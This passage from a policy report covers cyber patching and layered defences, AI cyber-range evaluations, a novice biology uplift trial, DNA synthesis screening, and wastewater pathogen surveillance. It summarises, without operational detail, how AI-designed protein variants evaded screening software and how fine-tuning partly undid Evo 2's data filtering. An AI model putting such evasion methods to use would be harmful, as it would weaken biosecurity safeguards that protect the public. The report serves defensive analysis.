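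Estimates of how quickly the PHP fix was installed differ widely. Wiz's data showed a 67% fall in vulnerable machines within a week. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that after nearly a week, the scanning company Censys found a fixed version on only about a quarter of the PHP services that revealed their version. Wiz's data presumably comes mostly from its own customers, who pay for security, while Censys scans the whole internet, including servers that nobody maintains. Censys may also overstate the problem, because suppliers often add a fix to an old version without changing its number. More than half of all PHP services hide their version, so Censys's figure excludes them.

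Both sources suggest that well-run organisations patch within days and that many others hardly react. About 4.3 million services a day moved to a fixed version in the two days after the release, but by the following Monday the rate had fallen to about 346,000 a day. The US government gave its agencies three days to patch after confirming that attackers were exploiting the flaws. On 19 November, more than half of the servers originally exposed were still unpatched, according to Censys figures in Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026).

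These scans miss most hospital and factory equipment, which sits on internal networks. Its owners may not know it contains PHP. A week after the release, the Dutch cyber security centre was tracking 757 products that might be affected. It had confirmed 218 as vulnerable and was still investigating 354.

Delays in installing repairs can disrupt hospitals. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm locked files on Windows computers and disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England. It spread through a flaw that Microsoft had repaired two months earlier. Attackers can now prepare much faster. The Center for AI Safety describes a test in which the security company Claroty used AI to develop working exploits for industrial refrigeration systems in 28 minutes, for about $6. Operators of such equipment may have to wait many months for a planned shutdown before they can install a repair, so a faster fix from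 the manufacturer helps only a little.

### Defences that work while a flaw is open

An intruder who gets into one machine usually wants more control over it, then access to other machines, and finally something to steal or disable. Defenders can interrupt the attack at each of these stages.

Automatic updates prevent the first break-in if a fix exists. The company behind Plex, a program for streaming films from a home server, released a fix for a flaw in early August 2026. In mid-October, a day after a researcher published the details of the flaw, attackers were installing software on servers whose owners had not updated. When no fix exists, an organisation can make the flawed program unreachable from the internet. The confirmed attacks on Palo Alto firewalls came through administrators' login pages that the owners had left open to the internet.

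Multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, also works at the first stage. In 2021, criminals entered the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US east coast, through an old account protected only by a password. The company shut its pipeline for several days. A second factor would probably have stopped that login, but it does nothing against the PHP flaws, which attackers can exploit without logging in. It also doesn't help if an attacker steals the browser files that keep a user logged in, as Epoch's Firefox attack could have done.

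Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access it needs, so that an intruder who takes over one of them gains little. In the firewall campaign, attackers who got in through PHP had to exploit a second flaw, in the Linux operating system, to gain full control. Having to take that extra step makes an attack harder and gives defenders another chance to detect it, although it didn't stop the attackers in this case.

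Network segmentation divides a network into parts and allows only necessary connections between them, which makes it harder for an attacker who breaks into one machine to reach others. A receptionist's computer, for example, does not need a connection to the controls of a water pump. But firewalls usually enforce these divisions, so an attacker who controls the firewall may be able to cross them. It should therefore be possible to manage a firewall only from a separate, protected part of the network.

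Monitoring can help defenders interrupt an intrusion at any stage after the break-in, if they respond in time. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that defenders should look for evidence that an attack has worked, such as a web server starting commands it never normally runs, rather than count attempts. The Linux project Alpine found that attackers had targeted its GitLab server, which stores its code, in October 2026. It couldn't rule out a break-in, so it rebuilt the server and replaced its passwords and secret keys. AI agents can issue commands many times faster than people, so some organisations will need to let software disconnect a suspicious machine before anyone has looked at it.

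Offline backups help an organization recover from an attack, because an intruder can't delete or encrypt a copy that isn't connected to anything. When the NotPetya attack wiped the shipping company Maersk's computers in 2017, a vital record of its users and network survived only because a power cut had taken a server in Ghana offline. Backups don't undo the theft of data, and a copy that nobody has tried to restore may not work.

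Manual fallback lets an essential service continue while its computers are down. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff restored it within hours by operating switches at the substations by hand. Manual fallback works only if enough people know how to run the equipment manually, and a utility that has automated its plants and cut its workforce may have lost that ability.

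### What an undefended test network can show

The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, test whether a model can link many steps into a complete intrusion. Scores on separate tasks don't show whether a model will retain what it found on one machine when it reaches the next. But nobody defends the ranges, so a model could succeed there with actions that would alert defenders on a real network.

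Even modest monitoring could change the result. Suppose each step of the institute's 32-step company network had a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that somebody acted on. If the alarms were independent, the chance of reaching the end unnoticed would be

$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$$

If each step had a 10% chance of triggering an alarm, the chance of finishing the attack undetected would fall to about 3%. Real alarms aren't independent, since a careful intruder may avoid all of them and a clumsy one may set off several, but a longer attack still gives defenders more opportunities to notice it. A model's success on the range is therefore better evidence of what it could do to a small firm with no overnight monitoring than to a bank with a security team on duty.

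AISI's finding that open models lag further on long attacks than on short tasks also gives some support to segmentation. Extra barriers make an attack longer, so they may currently be a bigger obstacle for attackers who rely on open models than for those who use the best closed ones. This benefit to defenders could disappear as open models get better at carrying out long plans.

### The costs of patching faster

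An update can break the systems it should protect. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. CrowdStrike had released it almost everywhere at once. If the company had first sent it to 1% of those machines and watched them for an hour, the fault would have crashed about 85,000. The remaining customers would have waited an hour longer for any protection the update offered, but such a delay is usually worth the reduced risk.

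Ament and colleagues recommend that browser makers move fixes from test versions to the main release sooner, or keep them private until they are ready to ship. A shorter test period lets more mistakes through, and keeping a fix private means fewer outsiders can check it. These risks are probably worth taking for a flaw that lets a web page read a visitor's files, but probably not for a minor one.

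People also make mistakes when they hurry. Alpine installed the wrong GitLab version before the October attack, and its next upgrade still lacked the repair because it used a different build of one component. An administrator who sees a new version number may wrongly believe the machine is safe.

Some fixes can wait. In October, PHP's developers found another way to run code on a server, but it worked only with an unusual configuration, so they published a setting that blocks it and scheduled the repair for the regular release on 19 November. Administrators also need to judge which fixes can wait, because there are too many flaws to treat each one as an emergency. Microsoft's largest update ever, in October 2026, addressed more than 1,400.

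Switching a service off keeps attackers out but is certain to disrupt its users immediately. On 21 October, operators had seen a video of a working attack on PHP and did not know how hard it would be to repeat on their own servers, so it was reasonable for most websites to go offline for a few hours. Some experts told ITPro three weeks later that the threat had been exaggerated, and judging by the confirmed break-ins, they may be right. A hospital can't shut down as easily, because closing its systems may harm patients as surely as an attack would.

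### A hospital that cannot patch for six weeks

A hospital's laboratory system might have a web interface written in PHP 7.4. If the supplier needed six weeks to adapt the fix and check that every test result still reached the right patient's record, the hospital couldn't turn the system off in the meantime, because doctors would depend on it.

The technicians first block all access to the laboratory system from the internet and allow connections only from the laboratory's own computers. The supplier's engineers can still log in remotely, but they need a second factor and the hospital must open the connection for them. Next, the technicians apply the workarounds that PHP's developers published, which reduce the risk without removing it. They then separate the laboratory system from patient records, except for the one channel that carries results. They make an offline backup and practise restoring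 it, while the laboratory staff rehearse sending urgent results on paper and by telephone.

Invented but plausible numbers show how much this could achieve. Say the exposed system has a 1% chance of a break-in each day, which amounts to 34% over 42 days:

$$1 - 0.99^{42} \approx 0.34$$

Blocking access to the laboratory system from the internet reduces the daily chance of an intrusion to 0.1%. An intruder in that system has a 50% chance of reaching and disabling patient records, and segmenting the network reduces this to 10%. Restoring the records takes 20 days without a good backup and four days with one.

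| Measures, each added to the ones above | Break-in within six weeks | Spread to patient records | Length of outage | Expected outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 50% | 20 days | 83 hours |
| No access from the internet | 4.1% | 50% | 20 days | 10 hours |
| Segmentation | 4.1% | 10% | 20 days | 2 hours |
| Tested offline backup | 4.1% | 10% | 4 days | 24 minutes |

The measures cut the expected outage by more than 99% before the supplier delivers anything. The benefit would be smaller if they shared a weakness, such as one administrator's password that opens both the firewall and the backup store. The 24 minutes is an average that includes a bad case in which the hospital works on paper for four days, so the rehearsals remain important even though they don't change any number in the table.

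When the update arrives, the technicians should search the system for signs of an intruder before they reconnect it, because the update closes the flaw but doesn't remove anyone who got in earlier. The hospital should also replace any passwords or keys stored on the machine, since they may have been stolen.

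## Keeping the materials for a biological attack out of reach

A biological attack requires physical materials, laboratory equipment and practical skill, whereas someone using an open-weight model to break into a computer may need little else besides an internet connection. Companies that make DNA to order can therefore stop some attackers by screening their orders, whichever model the attackers have used. This screening has gaps, and no US federal law requires every supplier to do it.

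### What a model can and can't supply

A language model may help a would-be attacker by explaining published research to someone without a biology degree, turning a vague aim into a plan, and suggesting why an experiment failed. Specialised biological models, trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, can propose new designs. Without AI, an attacker would need expert colleagues for much of this, and they may refuse or call the police.

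A model doesn't supply the materials, the equipment or a place to work. It also can't fully replace tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. A biologist who has grown cells for years can often see when something is wrong with them, but a novice may not notice and so won't know to ask the model for help.

Written tests miss much of this. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). But experts had written the questions, which therefore already described the problem in the right technical terms.

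### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that tested novices in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had spent at most two weeks on the relevant kinds of laboratory work, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could search the internet, but only one could use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone with harmless stand-ins on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

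The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of one person is almost no evidence about which group did better. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with anything from language models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

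Few people succeeded partly because they had to get through several hard tasks. If a novice had a 40% chance at each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would be

$$0.4^3 = 0.064$$

or about 6%. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them, and had chosen the number of participants accordingly. With the rates they actually saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

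Other measures slightly favour the models. In the group with language models, 69% managed to grow cells to the required standard, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. That group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that access to the models made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The models most likely gave a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with no benefit.

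Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching somebody do the work taught them things that text could not. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later reviewed the transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Incorrect advice, as well as a lack of tacit knowledge, therefore held the novices back.

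### Newer models and trained people

That second finding makes it risky to apply the trial's results to the models of late 2026. Better models could remove the difficulty that came from bad advice but leave the difficulty that came from poor manual skill, and nobody can tell from this trial how large each part was. Most of the models in the trial date from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly half a year, people can now download models much more capable than those the novices used, and remove their refusals.

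People may also have become better at using language models since the trial. In the trial, 40% of participants with access to the models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model identify the problem. But participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so practice alone may not help much.

The trial is even weaker evidence about trained biologists. They can recognise a wrong answer and ask a useful follow-up question, so the same model might help them more, but they also already know much of the information it could provide. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a project in which OpenAI and the company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. After more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, the cost of materials for a standard test protein had fallen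 from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running, and there was no comparison group, so the project shows that a model can be useful to professionals but not how much it adds. Researchers could measure that by randomising trained biologists, as Active Site did with novices. A reader commenting on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought about 100 biologists would probably be enough.

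In one respect, the trial may make an attack look easier than it is. Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory stocked with the materials. A real attacker would have to obtain all of that, and might have to order DNA from a company that screens orders.

### How a supplier checks an order

Biologists routinely order custom DNA online. Synthesis screening means checking these orders, and the people who place them, before delivery. Practice varies between companies, but a careful supplier goes through roughly these steps:

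1. **Customer check.** The supplier confirms who the customer is and whether they have a plausible reason to buy, such as a post at a genuine research institution.
2. **Sequence comparison.** Software compares the order with databases of sequences from known pathogens and toxins.
3. **Human review.** If the software finds a match, a specialist decides whether it means anything, since dangerous and harmless organisms share many genes. The supplier may ask the customer what the DNA is for.
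4. **Refusal.** If the answers don't resolve the concern, the supplier declines the order and may report it to the authorities.
5. **Record.** The supplier keeps details of the order, so that investigators can trace a suspicious sequence later.

The customer check and the sequence comparison work best together, because a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order a sequence that would be alarming in an order from a private address.

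Screening DNA orders costs money, delays some of them and occasionally means turning a customer away. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, writing as the head of a DNA supplier, asks for binding rules because a company that skips screening may win the orders that careful ones refuse. Leading manufacturers set up the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. But membership is voluntary, and a buyer who wants to avoid screening needs to find only one supplier that doesn't do it.

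### AI-redesigned proteins

Comparing an order with known sequences works less well if the order doesn't resemble any of them. Proteins with quite different sequences can have much the same shape and function, and AI design tools are good at finding such alternatives. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these alternatives could get past the suppliers' screening software.

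Researchers used freely available AI tools to design more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted the designs to four screening systems, as heise online's *Study* reports. The systems missed thousands of them. The researchers then worked with the systems' makers on an update, which was distributed before the study came out. After the update, the systems caught 97% of the variants that the researchers judged most dangerous, according to GlobalSpec.

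The study was done entirely on computers, and nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many of the missed designs would have been harmful. A redesigned protein may look right in a prediction but not work. An attacker would face the same uncertainty and would have to order the DNA and test the result to resolve it, risking discovery with each attempt. The study therefore found a fault in the software but did not show that anyone could exploit it.

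The updated software will also need further repairs, because it still starts from proteins already known to be dangerous. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought it would be much harder to predict which entirely new proteins might be harmful.

### Open models trained on biological data

The design tools in that study were open, as are many of the strongest specialised biological models. Some developers have filtered these models' training data too, leaving out the sequences of certain viruses.

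The best-known example is Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, released with its weights in 2025. Its developers trained it on DNA from all the main branches of life but excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. They reported that the model did poorly on those viruses, as intended.

Fine-tuning can partly undo this. Later in 2025, James Black and colleagues further trained Evo 2 on the genomes of viruses that infect people, which made it better at predicting the sequences of related viruses it had not seen. The gain was limited, and on one test relevant to misuse the altered model scored 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But Black and colleagues worked with the model's weights and a fairly small dataset, and a better-funded team might get further. Scientists also share most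 viral genomes in public databases, so these are easier to collect than the expert text needed to retrain a filtered language model.

Excluding data on human viruses also makes a model less useful for medicine, because it can't help design vaccines against those viruses. Approved researchers could use a full version through a monitored service, as with filtered language models.

In August 2026, the journal Science published work in which researchers from Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of 16 functioning viruses. These infect only bacteria, and the researchers hope to use such viruses as treatments. Still, the work is evidence that AI can help design a whole working virus, at least a simple one, when experts run the project. The researchers needed physical DNA to find out whether their designs worked, as anyone would.

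### Suppliers that don't screen and orders in several pieces

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) set out what they think screening should achieve by 2030. They work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that has long promoted screening. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It should be hard to tell which suppliers might let an order through, and legitimate customers should still get DNA cheaply and quickly.

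A simple calculation shows why hiding the weak suppliers matters. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, and nine in ten of those would catch a dangerous order. A buyer who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of refusal. If a refusal has no other consequence, the buyer can try elsewhere, and the chance of success within three attempts is

$$1 - 0.72^3 \approx 0.63$$

If the first refusal leads to a report that stops the buyer, the buyer's chance of success stays at 28%. But a buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen succeeds every time, however well the others screen.

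A buyer could also split an order into pieces that each look harmless. Researchers led from Ben-Gurion University in Israel have developed software that examines all the pieces in an order together and estimates how easily someone could combine them into a known toxin's sequence. It made no mistakes in telling disguised orders from harmless ones on the researchers' test data, according to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*. Real orders will be more varied than the test data. The method also can't help if the buyer orders the pieces from different suppliers, because each supplier sees only its own part. A screening service that works for many suppliers could in principle compare their orders, but customers would want assurance that it kept their research secret.

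Monrad and colleagues think that checking only gene-length DNA orders no longer gives enough protection, because there are new ways to join shorter pieces. They also warn that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless those methods are updated. They still expect screening to work, but say they would give it lower priority if technical advances made it much less reliable.

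### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make its own DNA, so no outside supplier sees what it is making. The obvious remedies are to check who buys the machine and to build screening into it. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the American government asked manufacturers in its 2024 framework to make their machines able to screen sequences before producing them.

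A benchtop synthesiser that screens jobs on its own needs regular updates to reflect what researchers have learnt since it was sold. One that must contact an outside screening service for every job avoids this problem but is less convenient for a laboratory that wants to keep its work confidential or has a poor connection. Makers may have no way to add either control to machines already in use. As far as Monrad and colleagues can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers.

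### What the law requires

The main American rule is a national policy on synthesis screening that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI's) *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it in detail. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. Certified suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that NIST has verified, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under approved conditions.

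This requirement is a condition of federal research funding, so it doesn't bind every buyer or seller. A researcher who violates it can lose their funding and be barred from federal money for up to five years. But a company or individual who takes no federal research money can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen.

An earlier framework, from 2024, also relied on funding conditions. President Trump ordered its revision or replacement in May 2025, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department. The replacement came 15 months late, and a future president could change it again. Only Congress can make the duty to screen general and lasting. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Department of Commerce to require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers, and the House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. In June 2026,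 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an interest in safeguards that others operate, but leading DNA manufacturers, which would have to do the screening, also signed the letter.

The United Kingdom has relied on voluntary guidance, issued in October 2024, that asks suppliers to screen customers and sequences. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments must adopt it before it becomes binding.

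| Measure | Legal status | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and EU export controls | Binding | Exporters of certain genetic material from listed pathogens |
| US screening policy, November 2026 | Funding condition, fully in force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding |
| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Proposals in the US Congress | Suppliers of synthetic DNA |
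| UK screening guidance, October 2024 | Voluntary | Suppliers and their customers |
| EU Biotech Act, December 2025 | Proposal when published | Suppliers in the EU |

A national rule can have some effect abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers. That incentive should work for a large company that sells to universities around the world, but it gives a small supplier with only local customers no reason to change.

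The American policy could also fail for lack of money. NIST has to write the standards, verify the software and test suppliers, but only as far as funding allows. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but said it was uncertain whether NIST would get the money, according to reporting in *Science* quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026).

### Why screening still works against a public model, and whom it misses

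Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker better answers, but a DNA supplier can still refuse an order, whether its design came from a language model, a specialised biological model or a textbook. Suppliers can also improve their checks after a model has become public. When Wittmann and colleagues found a fault in the screening software, suppliers could install an update before screening their next orders, whereas the developer of a published model can't make its users install one.

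Screening also forces an attacker to deal with someone who may become suspicious. An attacker can query a private copy of a model for months without anybody knowing, but has to give a supplier a name, a delivery address and a means of payment. The attacker can fake any of these, but inventing a convincing research institution takes effort and leaves records that police can follow.

Screening DNA orders is most useful against someone who has no pathogen, no access to a laboratory that keeps one and no machine for making DNA. A capable open model might also make the most difference to such a person, since an experienced virologist needs one less. Screening is much less useful against a government, which can make its own DNA.

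Checking DNA orders also misses people who don't need to order anything. In 2001, somebody posted letters containing deadly bacteria to American politicians and news organisations, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist who worked with the bacteria at a US Army laboratory. A separate White House policy of July 2026 deals with dangerous research inside institutions. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the head of the National Institutes of Health said the policy would hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for assessing and reporting risks.

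Dangerous material also travels by post and in luggage. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* notes that American border officers can seize a suspicious biological sample but have no standard procedure for identifying it, and that authorities have discovered some unlicensed laboratories only by accident. Monrad and colleagues are therefore starting work on other places to intervene, such as companies that run experiments for clients, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens. A novice who can't do the lab work might otherwise pay a company to do it without revealing the purpose.

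Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raises similar objections to the new American policy. As 王 reports, she points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch, and that the rules for benchtop synthesisers apply only to new machines. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but doesn't require it. Gronvall considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against a natural epidemic too.

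## Detecting and containing an outbreak

Some attackers may get past DNA screening, and it doesn't prevent natural epidemics. Once a contagious disease is spreading, people have to detect it, slow its spread (for example, by filtering air), and develop vaccines and treatments. They can do most of this without knowing whether the pathogen came from an animal, a laboratory accident or someone using an open-weight model. Monitoring for unknown viruses has improved considerably since 2022, but it covers few people and usually takes two weeks to produce a warning.

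### Esvelt's three-part plan

*Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) proposes a plan against both natural and deliberate pandemics. Esvelt, an MIT biologist and co-founder of SecureBio, would delay an attack by restricting research that identifies which viruses could cause a pandemic, holding those responsible for catastrophic accidents liable, and screening all DNA orders. He would detect an outbreak by sequencing wastewater at major airports every day, and defend against it by giving essential workers very good respirators and installing lamps that kill airborne germs indoors. He puts less trust in vaccines because they may come too late and may not work at all against some viruses.

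Detection has clearly improved since then. American laboratories now run a network that looks for unknown viruses in sewage, and its published samples go back to December 2023. Screening policy has also tightened. The respirator Esvelt wanted did not exist when he wrote, but he thought engineers could build it without any fundamental advance.

The plan targets diseases that spread from person to person. The anthrax bacteria in the 2001 letters do not spread this way, so they would not have produced a growing signal in a city's sewage. Masks and filters can still protect people from such bacteria, but only if they are already in use when someone opens the envelope.

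### How sequencing finds an unknown virus

Most monitoring programmes test for particular pathogens. The US National Wastewater Surveillance System, for example, found some of the first signs of the Omicron variant in 2021, according to *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024*. But a test for one virus will usually miss a different one.

Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, in short fragments called reads. Software compares these with databases of known organisms. It can also flag reads that look engineered, or that become more common at an exponential rate, as the genetic material of any spreading virus must.

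The difficulty is that nearly everything in sewage comes from harmless bacteria. If a laboratory reads N fragments and the virus makes up a share a of the genetic material, the expected number of reads from the virus is

$$E = N \times a$$

Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, estimated this share for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which is now called SecureBio Detection. They combined sequencing data from three American wastewater studies with local infection figures. When 1% of the population caught SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, in a single week, its share of the reads ranged from 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, depending on the study. In the best case, a billion reads would therefore include

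$$10^9 \times 2.4 \times 10^{-7} = 240$$

reads from the virus. In the worst case, they would include 0.4, so most samples would contain none.

Grimm and colleagues assumed that a laboratory needs 100 reads in total to recognise a virus. The table gives their estimates for one monitoring site. The costs cover laboratory processing and sequencing.

| Wastewater data from | Virus reads per billion at 1% weekly infections | Reads needed each week to detect the virus by the time 1% have had it | Yearly cost of detection at 1% | Yearly cost of detection at 0.01% |
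|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern California | 240 | 430 million | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| Southern California | About 60 | 1.7 billion | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| Ohio | 0.4 | 260 billion | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion |

The same virus costs about 80 times as much to detect in the Ohio data as in the Northern California data, even at the easier target. Sewers differ in how much rainwater they carry and how long waste takes to travel through them, and laboratories differ in how they prepare samples. The cost also depends on the type of virus. Norovirus, which people shed in large amounts in their faeces, would cost only $52,200 to $141,000 a year to detect at 1%, while influenza was too rare in these data for a reliable estimate.

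Laboratories can use molecular probes to pick out selected viruses before sequencing. This cut the cost of finding SARS-CoV-2 at 0.01% by a factor of 24 to 29. But the probes only work for the selected viruses, and they may make the system less sensitive to unknown ones.

### Coverage, cost and delay

The largest American network for this kind of monitoring is CASPER, in which SecureBio works with universities and other laboratories. According to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States*, CASPER had published data by December 2025 from 27 sites in nine states, serving 13 million people, or about 4% of the US population. A typical sample has about a billion reads. With one such sample a week, a site like the one in Northern California would reach 100 reads of a SARS-CoV-2-like virus when about 0.4% of people had been infected, while a site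 like the one in Ohio might never reach 100.

SecureBio (2026) reported that the network had detected measles 21 times, once from a single case among more than a million people. SecureBio acknowledges that it doesn't know how many cases the network missed. Lungfish (2026), another American sequencing project, reported finding measles in the wastewater of two states before the authorities there knew of any cases.

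In March 2026, CASPER's fastest result took seven days from collecting the sample to notifying a local health partner. The usual delay was still 14 days when SecureBio announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation to cut it to three days within a year. Most of the time saved should come from faster transport, automated laboratory work and better use of computers. The grant will also help raise the network's output to 80 billion reads a week. AI models already handle the obvious false alarms and have cut human reviewers' work by about 80%.

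Sampling travellers could give an earlier warning, because people on long flights can carry a virus between continents within a day. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already collects nasal swabs from arriving passengers, but SecureBio's *Piloting a promising approach to pathogen early warning* points out that the agency tests them only for known pathogens. IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed sequencing swabs at 20 airports for $44 million a year. Simulations suggest this would detect a new respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travellers had caught it, and that sequencing aircraft wastewater at six airports, for another $10 million, would detect one before 0.04% of air travellers had caught it.

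Laboratories can also process swabs faster than wastewater, according to IFP. Swabs can take under a day on a type of sequencer made by Oxford Nanopore, while wastewater takes up to two days on the more common Illumina machines. But sequencing on the Nanopore machines costs about $300 per billion letters of genetic code, compared with $3 on Illumina, according to the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025). The faster machines make sense for swabs because a virus is much less diluted in an infected nose than in a city's sewage, so finding it takes less sequencing.

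These plans are smaller than Esvelt's proposal to monitor all 328 US ports of entry, which he thought would cost less than $1 billion a year. RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* notes that governments have little evidence of how much detection they would get for their money, so it is hard to say which scale is right.

A warning is also useful only if someone acts on it. The Center for Health Security (2026) asks who would decide whether an unfamiliar sequence was contamination or the start of a pandemic, and who would have the authority to respond. In 2013, Israel's monitoring programme found poliovirus in sewage from the town of Rahat, and a mass vaccination campaign stopped the virus before it paralysed any children. But polio was already well understood, and a vaccine was available. With an unknown virus, officials might have to close schools with only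 a few hundred fragments of genetic code as evidence.

### How far transmission has to fall

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. If R is 3, then 100 infected people infect 300, who infect 900. The outbreak shrinks once R falls below 1. If protective measures prevent a fraction c of transmission, this requires

$$R \times (1 - c) < 1, \quad \text{so} \quad c > 1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

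If R = 3, transmission must fall by more than two thirds for the outbreak to shrink. For measles, whose R is often put at around 15 in a population without immunity, it must fall by more than 93%.

Several measures can achieve this together. Suppose a city improves the ventilation in its buildings, installs germ-killing lamps and persuades many people to wear good masks. The reductions below are invented, and the last column starts from 100 infected people.

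| Measures, each added to the ones above | Reduction | R | New infections in the fifth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.0 | 24,300 |
| Ventilation and filtration | 30% | 2.1 | 4,084 |
| Germ-killing lamps | 30% | 1.47 | 686 |
| Masks | 35% | 0.96 | 80 |

Even the first measure, which leaves the outbreak growing, prevents most of the infections in the fifth round and gives health agencies more time. But the calculation assumes that each measure reduces transmission everywhere. If 40% of infections happen at home, where people have neither lamps nor masks, R stays at 1.2 even if the city prevents every infection elsewhere. In that case, infected people also need somewhere to isolate, or cleaner air at home.

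### Respirators

Masks work only if people wear them. In a large trial in Bangladesh during the Covid-19 pandemic, a campaign to promote masks raised the share of people wearing them properly from about 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. Laboratory tests of a mask are therefore a poor guide to how much a campaign will reduce R.

Esvelt instead wanted to use respirators to keep food, water, power, policing and healthcare going during a very deadly pandemic, when workers might otherwise stay at home. He estimated that these services employ about 10% of Americans, or roughly 34 million people. He prefers a respirator in which a battery-powered fan blows filtered air into a mask. Perfect protection for 10% of people would lower R only from 3 to 2.7, which would not end the outbreak.

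Even good protective equipment may not prevent infection with a very contagious disease. By Esvelt's rough estimate, someone who shares a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to 10,000 infectious doses. A well-fitted powered respirator would block at least 99.94% of the virus, but the one to six doses it let through could still make the wearer ill.

### Ventilation, filtration and far-ultraviolet light

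Cleaner air protects even people who don't know or care that there is an outbreak. If the air in a room is well mixed, the amount of virus in it is roughly inversely proportional to how quickly clean air replaces the old air. Going from two air changes an hour to six therefore cuts the amount by about two thirds. Outside air and filtered air work equally well if they are equally clean. Aircraft get more than 20 changes an hour, but Esvelt considers this expensive and often noisy in an ordinary building. Ventilation also does little to protect someone talking face to face with an infected person.

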